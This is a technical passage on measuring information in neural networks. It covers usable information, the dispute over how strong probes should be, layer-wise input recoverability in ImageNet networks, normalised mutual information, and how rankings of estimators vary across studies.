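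Murphy and Bassett tested the method on a circuit of logic gates with ten inputs and one output. As the budget shrank, the model dropped the inputs in groups until only one remained, the input that passes through the fewest gates. They then computed the information in all 1,024 subsets of inputs and found that each subset the model had used was the most informative of its size.

*Information decomposition in complex systems via machine learning* (2023) applied the method to a harder classification problem, predicting whether a spot in a simulated sheet of glass was about to rearrange as the sheet deformed. The input was 100 measurements of how densely two types of particle were packed in rings around the spot.

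| Total information used | Accuracy, slowly cooled glass | Accuracy, rapidly cooled glass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 bit | 71.8% | 69.5% |
| 20 bits | 91.3% | 85.4% |

Beyond 20 bits, the accuracy was similar to that of a standard classifier that uses all the measurements. An unrestricted encoder could send the 91.3%-accurate prediction in one bit. The distributed version needs 20 because it must compress each measurement separately.

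The method also shows which measurements the bits come from. In the slowly cooled glass, the first bit combined fractions of a bit from several measurements, mostly the sparse ring nearest the centre for each type of particle. For these rings, the model distinguished only between densities above and below a threshold. As the budget grew, the model added information from rings further out. Most measurements contributed one bit or less, which is little enough to estimate accurately, and the upper and lower bounds on each contribution were about 0.01 bits apart.

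In *Interpretability with full complexity by constraining feature information* (2022), Murphy and Bassett used the method to predict how many bicycles people would hire in a city. With 2 bits, the model mainly distinguished commuting hours, the middle of the night and the rest of the day. With 4 bits, it also distinguished working days from other days. Murphy and Bassett warn that such results are easy to over-interpret, because the results show which values the model can distinguish but not how changing a value would alter the prediction.

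The totals depend on how one divides the input into features. Replacing the eighth coin with the parity of all eight loses no information, since the other seven coins and the parity determine the eighth. But classifier B would then need 1 bit instead of 8. Columns are a natural choice of features for tabular data, but photographs have no equally natural choice, because a single pixel means little by itself.

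### What a working compressor proves

Suppose a compressor uses 1,350 bits per image on average, and a classifier gives 98% of the decoded images the same label as the originals. Apart from sampling error, this proves R(0.02) is at most 1,350 bits. It does not show that the classifier needs 1,350 bits, because a better compressor might preserve as many labels with 500.

Compressors often use many more bits than they need. In one MNIST experiment, Dubois and colleagues reduced the rate from 358 to 131 bits, with similar accuracy, by training the encoder and the compression step together instead of one after the other. On ImageNet, a stronger penalty on message length reduced the rate from 1,350 to 963 bits and lowered accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points.

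A proof that a message is as short as possible must cover every possible encoder. The formula for equally common labels does this for unrestricted encoders, but it gives only the number of bits needed to send the label. For restricted encoders, we can sometimes check every option, as with the 1,024 subsets of circuit inputs. With 100 continuous measurements or a photograph, failing to find a shorter message does not prove that none exists.

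To test the upper bound fairly, the researcher has to fix the encoder and decoder before choosing the test images. Otherwise the decoder could store all 10,000 images, and the encoder could identify each one with 13.29 bits. The classifier must also stay unchanged, because retraining it on the decoded images would measure what a new classifier needs. The researcher can then count the bits in the messages and the predictions that change, without estimating mutual information.

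## Measuring the information a limited decoder can recover

Mutual information counts every bit that any decoder could extract from a layer, however much computation that would take. The later layers of a network are a limited decoder, so a layer can hold information that the rest of the network can't decode. As an extreme example, encrypting a layer's activations with a fixed key is a one-to-one mapping, so it leaves I(X;T) and I(T;Y) unchanged, but the result would be effectively noise to the later layers.

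Ordinary networks do the reverse and make information easier to read. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier on the activations of each block of ResNet-50 to predict the ImageNet label. The error was 99% at the input, 76% after seven blocks, 51% after 13 and 31% after all 16. By the data processing inequality, information about the label can't have increased along the way. (Part of the improvement may come from the size of the layers. To save memory, Alain and Bengio averaged each filter's output over the image, which left 256 numbers in the first blocks and 2,048 in the last.)

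### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed counting only what a chosen family of decoders, V, can extract. A decoder f receives the activations T and assigns a probability to each label. The uncertainty that remains for the family is the log loss of its best member:

H_V(Y|T) = min over f in V of the average of log₂ (1/f[T](Y)).

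H_V(Y) is the same minimum for decoders that receive no activations. The usable information is the difference:

I_V(T→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|T).

Every decoder must have the option of ignoring its input, so the difference is never negative. If V contains all possible decoders, usable information equals the mutual information I(T;Y). If V is smaller but can still match the overall frequencies of the labels, usable information is at most I(T;Y), and enlarging V never lowers it.

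Unlike mutual information, usable information can depend on which variable is used to predict the other. Multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but no known fast algorithm for ordinary computers recovers them from the product. For a family of fast decoders, the primes therefore have far more usable information about the product than the product has about the primes.

Processing can also increase usable information, as decryption does. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) disagrees, arguing that processing creates no new information and only makes existing information more usable. The second description is more accurate, because the inequality is a theorem about mutual information and still holds.

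### The exclusive-or of two bits

Let X be two fair bits, and let Y be 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. Y is the exclusive-or, or parity, of the bits, so this is a two-coin version of classifier B. The two bits together determine Y, and I(X;Y) is 1 bit.

A linear decoder computes a score s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and gives the label 1 a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−s)). It needs low scores for 00 and 11 and high scores for 01 and 10. But the scores for 00 and 11 add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b, and so do the scores for 01 and 10. Let m be half of this sum. Because the log loss is a convex function of the score, the average loss is lowest when all four scores equal m. It is then

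½ log₂(1 + e^m) + ½ log₂(1 + e^(−m)),

which is smallest at m = 0, where it equals 1 bit. Guessing without any input also costs 1 bit, so the usable information is zero.

Two hidden ReLU units are enough to extract the whole bit. If h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), then h₁ − 2h₂ is 1 when x₁ and x₂ differ and 0 when they match. A decoder with the score 20(h₁ − 2h₂) − 10 has a loss below 0.0001 bits, and larger weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

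Suppose a network's layer outputs h₁ − 2h₂. A linear decoder can extract 1 bit about Y from this output but none from the layer's input, although both have 1 bit of mutual information with Y.

Usable information also distinguishes the two eight-coin classifiers, even though the three layers of both retain 4, 2 and 1 bits about the input. For a linear decoder predicting the classifier's output, every layer of classifier A has 1 bit of usable information. In classifier B, only the third layer has 1 bit. The first two have none, because the parity of several fair bits is uncorrelated with each individual bit.

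### Training and checking the decoder

Measuring usable information in a real layer takes two trained decoders. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, set out the procedure for text, and it works the same way for the layers of an image classifier:

1. Fix the family of decoders, such as all linear ones, before looking at any results.
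2. Train one decoder to predict the label from the activations. Train another on a constant input, from which it can learn only how common each label is.
3. Compute the average log loss of each decoder on held-out images.
4. Subtract the first decoder's loss from the second's.

With ten equally common classes, the decoder without activations has a loss of 3.32 bits. If the decoder with activations has a loss of 0.50 bits, the layer has 2.82 bits of usable information about the label.

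Overfitting lowers the estimate. When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models for ten epochs, the estimates fell to their lowest point although accuracy had barely dropped, because the models assigned less probability to the correct labels long before they began to choose wrong ones. Xu and colleagues proved that, for decoders of limited complexity, the sampling error typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of images, so using four times as many images halves the error. General estimators of mutual information have no comparable guarantee for wide layers.

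A high figure may not be a result of training, so one should repeat the measurement on the same network with random weights. Alain and Bengio found that the error of their linear classifiers fell from 8% to 2% over the layers of an untrained MNIST network, just from passing the digits through random filters.

The shuffling check for mutual information estimates also works here, with the decoder retrained on shuffled labels. A clearly positive estimate on held-out images suggests a fault, such as the same images appearing in both the training and held-out sets.

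Shuffling the labels sometimes has to preserve a shortcut that the decoder might use. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), decoders predict whether a hidden state from a language model's written reasoning will produce the right answer when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a decoder could score well by recognising position alone. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 decoders still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

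### The dispute over weak and strong probes

Researchers often call a decoder trained on a hidden layer a "probe", and they disagree about how powerful it should be. The main arguments come from work on language models, where a typical task is to label each word as a noun, verb or other part of speech.

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) argued that a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the layer encodes. To test for this, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can learn these tags only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one, and measured it on ELMo, a language model from 2018.

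| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The stronger probe gained a tenth of a point on the real task and more than 21 points on the meaningless one. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer (96.6%) but more selective (31.4), perhaps because it is harder to identify individual words from that layer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, says that when selectivity is low, we can't tell what the probe has exploited. Low selectivity doesn't show that the property is absent.

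Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the strongest probe available. The loss of any probe gives a lower bound on mutual information,

I(T;Y) ≥ H(Y) − loss,

and a better probe brings the bound closer to the true value. On this view, learning the task and finding the information are the same thing, and selectivity penalises probes for memorising, which is part of knowing a language.

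But Pimentel and colleagues also showed that this argument undermines probing. BERT, another language model, almost certainly gives each sentence different activations. If so, the activations hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence does, and so would activations from almost any random weights. A perfect probe would therefore measure a property of the language rather than of BERT. Their own estimates still depended on the limits of their probes. In six of eleven languages, BERT's activations seemed to have slightly less information about parts of speech than a fixed list of word vectors, even though the activations determine the word and therefore its vector. They concluded that researchers should instead define and measure how easy information is to extract.

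Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, replied that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They measure usable information instead, and treat the family of decoders as a hypothesis about how the network encodes a property. Their method can also exclude information that a simpler input already provides. One probe receives the simpler input together with the layer, another receives only the simpler input, and the difference in their losses measures what the layer adds. ELMo's first and second layers added 0.22 and 0.20 bits about parts of speech to what its word vectors provided. Probing the layers and the word vectors separately and subtracting the results gave 0.20 and 0.16 bits, which exaggerated the drop from the first layer to the second.

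Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, allow a strong probe but penalize its complexity. They count the bits needed to send all the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe. In one version, the sender avoids describing the probe directly by transmitting the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides retrain the same probe on everything sent so far. If the layer encodes the property simply, the probe soon predicts well and later blocks need few bits. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with two hidden layers was 97.5% accurate on parts of speech and 91.9% accurate on random tags, but sending the parts of speech took 96,000 bits and sending the random tags took 515,000.

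*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) builds a more general measure, epiplexity, on a similar idea. For an observer with limited computing power, the shortest description of the data consists of a model and the remaining randomness, and epiplexity is the length of the model part.

*Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) reports that there is still no consensus on how complex a probe should be. This is partly because the right probe depends on what is being measured. A strong probe is the right choice for a lower bound on I(T;Y), but a decoder meant to measure what the network itself can use should resemble the layers that follow. In an image classifier, a linear step usually turns the last hidden layer into scores, so a linear decoder is a natural choice there. An early layer feeds many nonlinear layers, so a linear decoder may miss much of what they can use.

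### Recovering the input in nine ImageNet networks

A decoder can also try to recover the input instead of a label. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) describe this as the most fine-grained task, because any label that the input determines is a coarser version of the input.

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied this idea in October 2026 to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Rebuilding a whole image from a wide layer would take an enormous decoder. But a convolutional layer processes one small patch of its input at a time, so they decoded single patches. For each layer, they took one patch from each of 40,000 images, computed the layer's output for it, and fitted the linear decoder that best rebuilt the patch from that output.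 They then tested the decoder on patches from 8,000 other images. Recoverability is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder reproduces:

R² = 1 − (average squared error)/(variance of the patches).

This measure is a form of usable information. Xu and colleagues showed that R² multiplied by the variance is the usable information for linear decoders whose predictions are Gaussian with a fixed spread. But R² is a share of variance, not a number of bits. It also describes each layer's own input, which after the first layer is the previous layer's activations. A recoverability of 0.3 in the last layer therefore does not mean that 30% of the photograph remains.

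Counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position, recoverability started near 1.0 and ended between 0.1 and 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. In MobileNetV2 it fell only to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0 it rose from 0.49 to 0.79 at the last such layer.

Effective compression predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. A layer turns each input patch into one number per filter. Four layers of ResNet-50, for example, each turn 1,152 numbers into 128. To calculate effective compression, Spiridonov and colleagues counted the independent directions that account for 98% of the variance in a layer's input patches, then divided by the layer's number of filters. This ratio's rank correlation with recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 in the eight networks with enough layers to analyse.

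| Layer | Effective compression | Recoverability |
|---|---|---|
| First | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| Second | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| Third | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| Fourth | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Much of the pattern therefore follows from how many filters a layer has and how varied its input is. To see what training adds, Spiridonov and colleagues gave each layer random weights and decoded the same patches. They also included four more networks trained on small images, for 13 in total. In 10 of the 13, the decoder recovered the patches better on average with random weights than with trained ones. The difference was largest in AlexNet, at 0.103. In four of the 13, it was less than 0.01 in either direction, which they consider too small to distinguish from the effects of the decoder.

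The differences are small partly because opposing changes cancel out. Copying only the directions in which the trained weights stretch the input (their singular vectors) onto a random layer raised recoverability in 11 of the 13 networks. Copying only the amounts of stretching lowered it in all 13, as did copying how often each unit is active.

### Checking recoverability against true information

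Spiridonov and colleagues also tried larger, nonlinear decoders, for which they had set two standards in advance. One required at least 80% of the cases tested to change by less than 0.01 when the decoder was made four times wider, but only 63% did. The failures were all in layers that compress their input, so the figures for those layers are lower bounds. In 18 of 20 comparisons, though, the largest decoder and the linear one gave the same result on whether trained or random weights allowed better recovery.

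The second standard required at least 90% of cases to have an R² below 0.1 when the decoder trained on shuffled patches, but only 58% did. Spiridonov and colleagues attribute the scores above 0.1 to memorisation, which is puzzling because memorised patches should not help with new ones. The score may give some credit for predicting an average patch.

Comparing recoverability with mutual information required cases where both could be calculated exactly. The test inputs were black-and-white patches of 3 by 3 pixels, which have at most 512 patterns, passed through small artificial layers with added noise. The rank correlation between recoverability and the information retained was 0.97 for the best possible decoder, 0.90 for a small nonlinear one and 0.85 for a linear one. The hardest comparison, and the one closest to the main experiment, was between layers trained on a classification task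 and random layers. In that comparison, the linear decoder identified the layer with more information only 68% of the time.

In a second check, they modelled the input patches of four ResNet-18 layers as Gaussian. In three layers, the trained filters carried less information than random ones at every noise level, for example 206 bits against 261. Yet in two of these three, the trained filters allowed better recovery when the noise was low.

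The rankings can differ because R² gives most weight to the directions in which the input varies most, while mutual information depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio in each direction. Suppose an input has two independent Gaussian directions, with 99% and 1% of the variance. One layer transmits only the first, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 63. It carries 3 bits, and a decoder can recover 97% of the input's variance. Another layer transmits both directions, each with a ratio of 15. It carries 4 bits, but a decoder can recover only 94% of the variance.

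### Recoverable information that the classifier ignores

Usable information is easier to estimate than mutual information, but it depends on the decoder as well as the network. If a layer stores two bits separately, one decoder recovers 0 bits of information about their exclusive-or and another recovers 1 bit, and both figures are correct. Almudévar and Ortega make the same point about comparing two layers, which may appear different with a limited decoder but identical with a more powerful one.

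A decoder can also recover information that the network never uses. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes language models trained on tasks that either did or did not require a grammatical property, such as the tense of a verb. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases.

A network may fail to use even information that it needs. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examines trials in which a language model chose a wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one set of these trials, a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% by chance.

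Testing whether a network uses information requires changing its activations and observing the output. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), probes often recovered a word's category from the language model Qwen3 14B, but the directions they identified only weakly influenced the model's predictions. Amnesic probing removes the information that a probe has found and measures how the network's behaviour changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), the method's inventors found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the task depends on the information, and later researchers added that the removal must be complete and leave unrelated information intact.

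## Comparing information measures between models

If researchers measure 40 bits about the input in a hidden layer of one classifier and 25 in another, the gap may come from the images, the choice of layer, the noise, the estimator, the number of samples or the list of labels rather than from how much of its input each classifier uses. A ranking by bits means little unless researchers keep all six the same or know how much each one affects the measurement.

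### What has to match

A perfect classifier with 1,000 labels makes predictions that carry 9.97 bits about the image when the images are balanced across all its categories, but only 3.32 bits when they are balanced across just ten of them. A comparison of two models therefore needs the same images in the same proportions, and the images must be either held out from both models or used to train both. Overfitting can lower the estimate of a layer's information about the label on held-out images late in training, as Geiger notes in *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (2020), a review of studies that plot this information against the layer's information about the input.

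Layers in the same position can differ greatly in size between models. The last hidden layer has 512 activations in ResNet-18 and 4,096 in VGG-16, so at 2 bits per independent activation it would carry 1,024 bits in ResNet-18 and 8,192 in VGG-16. In a ResNet, whose blocks add their output to a copy of their input, the figure also depends on whether it is measured before or after the addition. The choice of layer also changed the attribution maps measured in bits.

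The added noise has to be the same size relative to the spread of each network's activations. Suppose researchers add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to two networks whose Gaussian activations have standard deviations of 0.5 and 2. The signal-to-noise ratios are 25 and 400, so each activation carries 2.35 bits in the first network and 4.32 in the second. Networks that compute the same function can differ this much, as the rescaling calculation showed. Saxe and colleagues, whom Geiger quotes, admitted that with added noise, different architectures may "no longer be compared in a common currency of mutual information".

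Comparing two models requires using the same estimator for both, but this is not enough, because the estimator's error can depend on the true value. If two layers carry 6 and 12 bits, InfoNCE with batches of 256 images gives at most 5.7 bits for the first and 7.9 for the second, so the 6-bit gap can shrink to about 2 bits. Foresti and colleagues add that critic-based methods need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the true information.

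Even the plug-in estimate, which simply counts activation patterns, depends on the number of samples. If a layer gives every image its own pattern, the estimate is 13.29 bits for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and 15.61 bits for the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a difference of 2.3 bits due only to the number of images.

The label set limits any information about the label to log₂ k bits for k classes, and it can reverse a ranking.

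### A ranking that reverses

Which of two models conveys more information can depend on whether it is measured in bits or as a fraction of the maximum possible. Suppose one model chooses between two classes with 99% accuracy, and another chooses among 1,000 classes with 60% accuracy. With k equally common classes and evenly spread errors at rate e, I(Y;Ŷ) equals the capacity given earlier, log₂ k − h(e) − e log₂(k − 1). This is 1 − 0.08 = 0.92 bits for the two-class model and 9.97 − 0.97 − 3.99 = 5.0 bits for the 1,000-class model. The maximum is 1 bit for the two-class model and 9.97 bits for the 1,000-class model, so the two-class model reaches 92% of its maximum and the 1,000-class model 50%.

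Bits are the right unit for measuring how much someone who knows nothing else about the image learns from a prediction. The fraction is better for judging how close each model is to solving its own task.

Both comparisons depend on the assumption about errors. If the 1,000 classes formed 500 pairs and the model only ever confused the two members of a pair, it would transmit 8.99 bits at the same 60% accuracy. That is 90% of its maximum, almost the same percentage as for the two-class model.

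Two classifiers with the same accuracy on a two-class task can also transmit different amounts of information if they report their confidence. According to *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (2021), a classifier with 70% accuracy can transmit anything from 0.12 to 0.4 bits. It transmits 0.12 bits if it reports 70% confidence in every answer. It transmits 0.4 bits if it reports 100% confidence on 40% of the inputs and 50% on the rest, which also gives 70% accuracy.

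Brain-computer interface researchers use the same formula to compare devices that offer different numbers of choices, and they divide the result by the time each choice takes. In *Symbiotic brain-machine drawing via visual brain-computer interfaces*, a user selects one of ten targets every four seconds, which allows at most 0.83 bits per second. The formula needs far less data than a full table of errors, but *Performance assessment in brain-computer interface-based augmentative and alternative communication* warns that it can give unexpected results when errors are uneven.

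### Choosing what to divide by

The most common way to normalise mutual information between two sets of labels is to divide it by the average of their entropies, ½[H(Y) + H(Ŷ)]. In *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023) object that this average depends on the model's output as well as on the true labels, so normalising can change which model scores higher.

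Dividing mutual information by the average of the label and output entropies can reverse the ranking of two classifiers. Suppose the classes are cats, dogs, cars and trucks, all equally common. One classifier calls every animal a cat and every vehicle a car. It is right half the time and transmits 1 bit, with an output entropy of 1 bit. A second is right 85% of the time, with evenly spread errors, and transmits 1.15 bits, with an output entropy of 2 bits. Dividing by the average entropy gives 0.67 for the first and 0.58 for the second. Dividing by H(Y), the entropy of the true labels, which is 2 bits for both, gives 0.50 and 0.58 and keeps the original order. Jerdee and colleagues show that dividing by H(Y) is the only normalisation that always keeps the order and gives a perfect match a score of 1.

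Changing only the denominator does not solve a second problem that Jerdee and colleagues describe, which affects hidden layers more than predicted labels. A labelling that puts every object in its own group has the highest possible mutual information with the true labels, although we learn nothing about them from it. A wide layer that gives every image its own pattern has the same advantage. Jerdee and colleagues therefore also subtract the bits needed to describe the table of counts, which reduces the score for one group per object to zero. When they compared algorithms that divide networks into communities, the usual score was often highest for one that found far too many groups. Changing only the denominator made this worse, because dividing by the average entropy had partly penalised the extra groups.

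Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, work with effective numbers of classes instead of bits. If H(Y|Ŷ) bits of uncertainty remain after a prediction, the user is as uncertain as if choosing among 2 to the power H(Y|Ŷ) equally likely classes. Their entropy-modulated accuracy is 1 divided by this number. Their normalised information transfer factor, or NIT factor, is

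NIT = 2^I(Y;Ŷ) / k,

which runs from 1/k for a useless classifier to 1 for a perfect one. The two measures are equal when all classes are equally common.

Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno applied both measures to a contest in which ten teams used recordings of brain activity to identify which of five kinds of video a person was watching. The winning classifier had an accuracy of 68.0% and a NIT factor of 0.386. The fourth-place classifier had an accuracy of 62.2% but the highest NIT factor, 0.407. It mostly confused short clips with other short clips and long clips with other long ones, so even its wrong answers were informative. The two researchers would have given this classifier first prize.

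Within one contest, the NIT factor ranks classifiers in the same order as the bits do, but it can mislead when label sets differ. In the reversal example, the two-class model scores 0.95, while the 1,000-class model scores 0.03 because about 31 effective classes remain out of 1,000. A two-class model that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a 1,000-class model with evenly spread errors would need an accuracy of about 93.5% to match it. The NIT factor is therefore useful for measuring how many candidates a prediction leaves open, but not for comparing tasks of different sizes unless the score for guessing is also given. *Enhancing Confusion Entropy (CEN) for binary and multiclass classification* makes the broader criticism that the NIT factor and entropy-modulated accuracy each capture only one aspect of a classifier's performance.

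None of these denominators helps with information about the input. The natural choice is H(X), but the entropy of natural photographs is unknown. Treating a test set of N images as the whole distribution makes H(X) equal to log₂ N, but then any deterministic layer that maps each image to a different output scores 100%.

### How conclusions varied across 20 studies

Geiger's review shows how much conclusions can vary with the network and estimator. It covers 20 studies that tracked the information in hidden layers during training. Six found compression, meaning a fall in the estimate of I(X;T), five found none, and nine had mixed results.

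Three groups trained similar networks on MNIST, each with one wide hidden layer followed by narrow layers of 20 units, but they used different estimators and got different results.

| Estimator | Tanh network | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Added noise of fixed variance | Compression | No compression |
| Kernel method with a learned width | Compression | Compression |
| Random hashing of binned activations | Compression | Compression |

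The noise level alone could also change the result. With fixed noise, small ReLU networks trained on the 12-digit binary patterns from the original 2017 experiments did not compress. Another group adjusted the noise each epoch to the largest activation in the layer and saw compression late in training. Architecture also mattered. In convolutional layers, the estimates usually stayed near log₂ N throughout training because almost every image kept its own activation pattern.

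Geiger concludes that information planes from different estimators "are not directly comparable", even though their axes have the same labels. Two studies can contradict each other only if they use the same estimator.

Geiger's explanation is geometric and extends the earlier point about binning. A finite estimate for a deterministic network depends on how far apart the activations are relative to the bin size or the noise. Suppose a test set has 512 images in four equally common classes. If each image falls in its own bin, the estimate of I(X;T) is log₂ 512 = 9 bits. If each class has its own bin, that estimate drops to 2 bits, while the estimate of I(T;Y) stays at its maximum of 2 bits. If all the activations shrink into a single bin, both estimates are zero.

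An estimate can therefore fall because the activations cluster or because they shrink. Tanh units tend to cause clustering, and weight decay tends to cause shrinking. ReLU activations often spread out during training, which raises the estimate when the bins have a fixed width. This explanation fits binning, added noise and nearest-neighbour methods well. It is less clear whether it fits estimators that train a neural network, and it does not apply to networks with discrete activations, where a fall in I(X;T) is a real loss of information.

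The width of a layer also affects the estimate. In one network, a layer of 12 units came after a layer of two, and the estimate of I(X;T) was higher for the wider layer throughout training. By the data processing inequality, the true value can't be higher for the later layer. But a wide layer has more combinations of bins to spread the images over, so its estimate can be higher.

Estimates of a model's information about the label can rank models wrongly, even though that information is finite. In one study, a simple three-layer network had a higher estimate on MNIST than a six-layer convolutional network that was much more accurate. In another, the estimate for the last layer was about 1 bit, although the network was 96.93% accurate. Fano's inequality implies that a network with that accuracy on ten equally common digits has at least 3.03 bits of information about the label.

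Geiger found the evidence against a causal link between compression and performance on new images more convincing than the evidence for one. Nothnagel and Geiger later reached a similar conclusion with binary networks, where the information is finite.

### Information and clustering in about 500 models

If the estimates mostly reflect geometry, we can use networks with finite information to test whether low information really goes with tight clusters. Adilova and colleagues, including Geiger, trained about 500 models to test this. They used eight combinations of architecture and data, with architectures ranging from small fully connected networks to a transformer and data from four image collections and one collection of news articles.

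Half the set-ups used the conditional entropy bottleneck, which uses learned noise and gives an upper bound on I(X;T|Y), the information about the input beyond the label. The researchers trained each of these networks with seven weights on classification accuracy relative to the information penalty, using five random seeds for each weight.

For the other half, which used continuous (Gaussian) dropout, they kept the noise fixed and added a term to the training objective that encouraged or discouraged clustering. They estimated I(X;T) with the difference of entropies, because there were too few images per class to estimate I(X;T|Y). The two quantities differ by I(T;Y), which is at most the logarithm of the number of classes and much smaller than the estimates. Subtracting that maximum changed the correlations by at most 0.02.

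To measure clustering, they took each pair of classes, added the variances of the activations within the two classes, and divided by the squared distance between the class centres. The clustering score is half the average of this ratio over all pairs, so a low score means tight, well-separated clusters. For two classes that each have a variance of 1, the score is 0.01 if their centres are 10 apart and 0.25 if they are 2 apart.

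The range of values differed greatly between architectures and data sets, so Adilova and colleagues ranked the models within each set-up, scaled the ranks to run from 0 to 1, and pooled them. Their correlations therefore compare models only within a set-up and do not show whether a ResNet carries more bits than a VGG network.

In the bottleneck networks, the correlation between information and the clustering score was −0.75 on training data and −0.83 on test data. A low score means tight clusters, so models with tighter clusters tended to carry more information, the opposite of what one would expect from the geometric account. In the dropout networks, the correlation on training data was −0.46. A separate analysis by seed, which left out one set-up, gave −0.51 ± 0.04 on training data and a weaker, less certain −0.28 ± 0.14 on test data.

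A simple model explains how this can happen. Let a layer have two activations. Each image lands near the centre of its class, with variance s in each activation because images of the same class differ, and the network then adds noise with variance n. The information beyond the label is

I(X;T|Y) = log₂(1 + s/n) bits.

The information depends on the ratio of s to n, but the tightness of the clusters depends on their sum.

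| Spread within a class, s | Noise, n | Information | Total variance around the centre, s + n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.15 bits | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 bits | 2 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 bits | 0.02 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 6.66 bits | 0.0101 |

If the noise grows while the spread stays the same, the information falls and the clusters loosen, so information correlates negatively with the clustering score. The bottleneck networks could lower their information this way. If the noise is fixed and training pulls the images of each class together, the information falls as the clusters tighten, and the correlation is positive. Geiger and others saw this in earlier work with fixed noise.

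The correlation also changed sign among the dropout networks. It was −0.54 for a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100 photographs, but 0.27 and 0.37 for two versions of VGG11 that differed in one setting of the clustering term. The DenseNet underfitted, while one VGG11 version trained normally and the other overfitted. Adilova and colleagues suggest that these differences in generalisation may be a confounder, affecting both information and clustering and so creating a correlation between them.

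They offer this as a conjecture, and three cases are not enough to test it. The DenseNet differs from the VGG11 networks in architecture and data as well as in generalisation. The estimates from the dropout networks may also depend on the estimator.

### A stability test

One cautious approach is to fix the estimation procedure and interpret only relative values. *Uncovering Neural Learning Dynamics Through Latent Mutual Information* (Issitt, Merino and colleagues, 2026) does this for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The study averaged each channel (the output of one filter) over the image, sorted the averages into 20 bins, and used the same estimator for every layer and network. Information about the label rose with depth, while changes in information about the input during training depended on the architecture and activation function. ReLU networks tended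 to gain information about the input, tanh networks could gain or lose it, and high accuracy did not require compression.

As with Alain and Bengio's linear classifiers, the rise in label information with depth probably means only that the label becomes easier to read, here from averaged and binned activations. Within each network, though, removing the channels ranked highest for label information reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of random channels. In VGG-16, removing the six to eight channels most informative about a class typically lowered accuracy on that class by 1.5 to 2%, compared with 0.1 to 0.3% for the controls. The rankings did not carry over between networks. Moving the most informative channels into a network of the same design, trained from another seed, reduced accuracy about as much as moving random ones.

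To find out whether a ranking of several models is stable, one can repeat the measurement under different conditions:

1. Train each model from at least three random seeds, and measure all of them on the same held-out images.
2. Use two estimators that work differently. Binning and nearest-neighbour methods both depend on distances between activations, so they may agree for the same wrong reason.
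3. Measure two layers, chosen by a rule that applies to every architecture, such as the last hidden layer and the layer halfway through the network.
4. Repeat the measurements on the same architectures with random weights.
5. Rank the models under each condition, and compute the rank correlation between the orders.

For n models without ties, the rank correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / [n(n² − 1)],

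where d is the difference between a model's ranks in the two orders. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The following ranks for six models are invented.

| Model | Main measurement | Other estimator | Other layer | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| F | 6 | 5 | 3 | 6 |
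| Correlation with the main measurement | | 0.89 | −0.37 | 0.94 |

The two estimators agree well, but the order of the models changes completely at the other layer, so any claim that model A uses more of its input than model F needs to name the layer. The random networks have almost the same order as the trained ones, so the ranking seems to come mostly from the architectures and to reflect little of what the models learned.

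Rankings of only a few models often match by chance. Two unrelated rankings of three models are identical one time in six, and two unrelated rankings of six models have a correlation of 0.89 or more 1.7% of the time. If the comparison covers several data sets, one should compute the correlations within each data set, because two estimators can give similar differences between data sets but rank the models differently.

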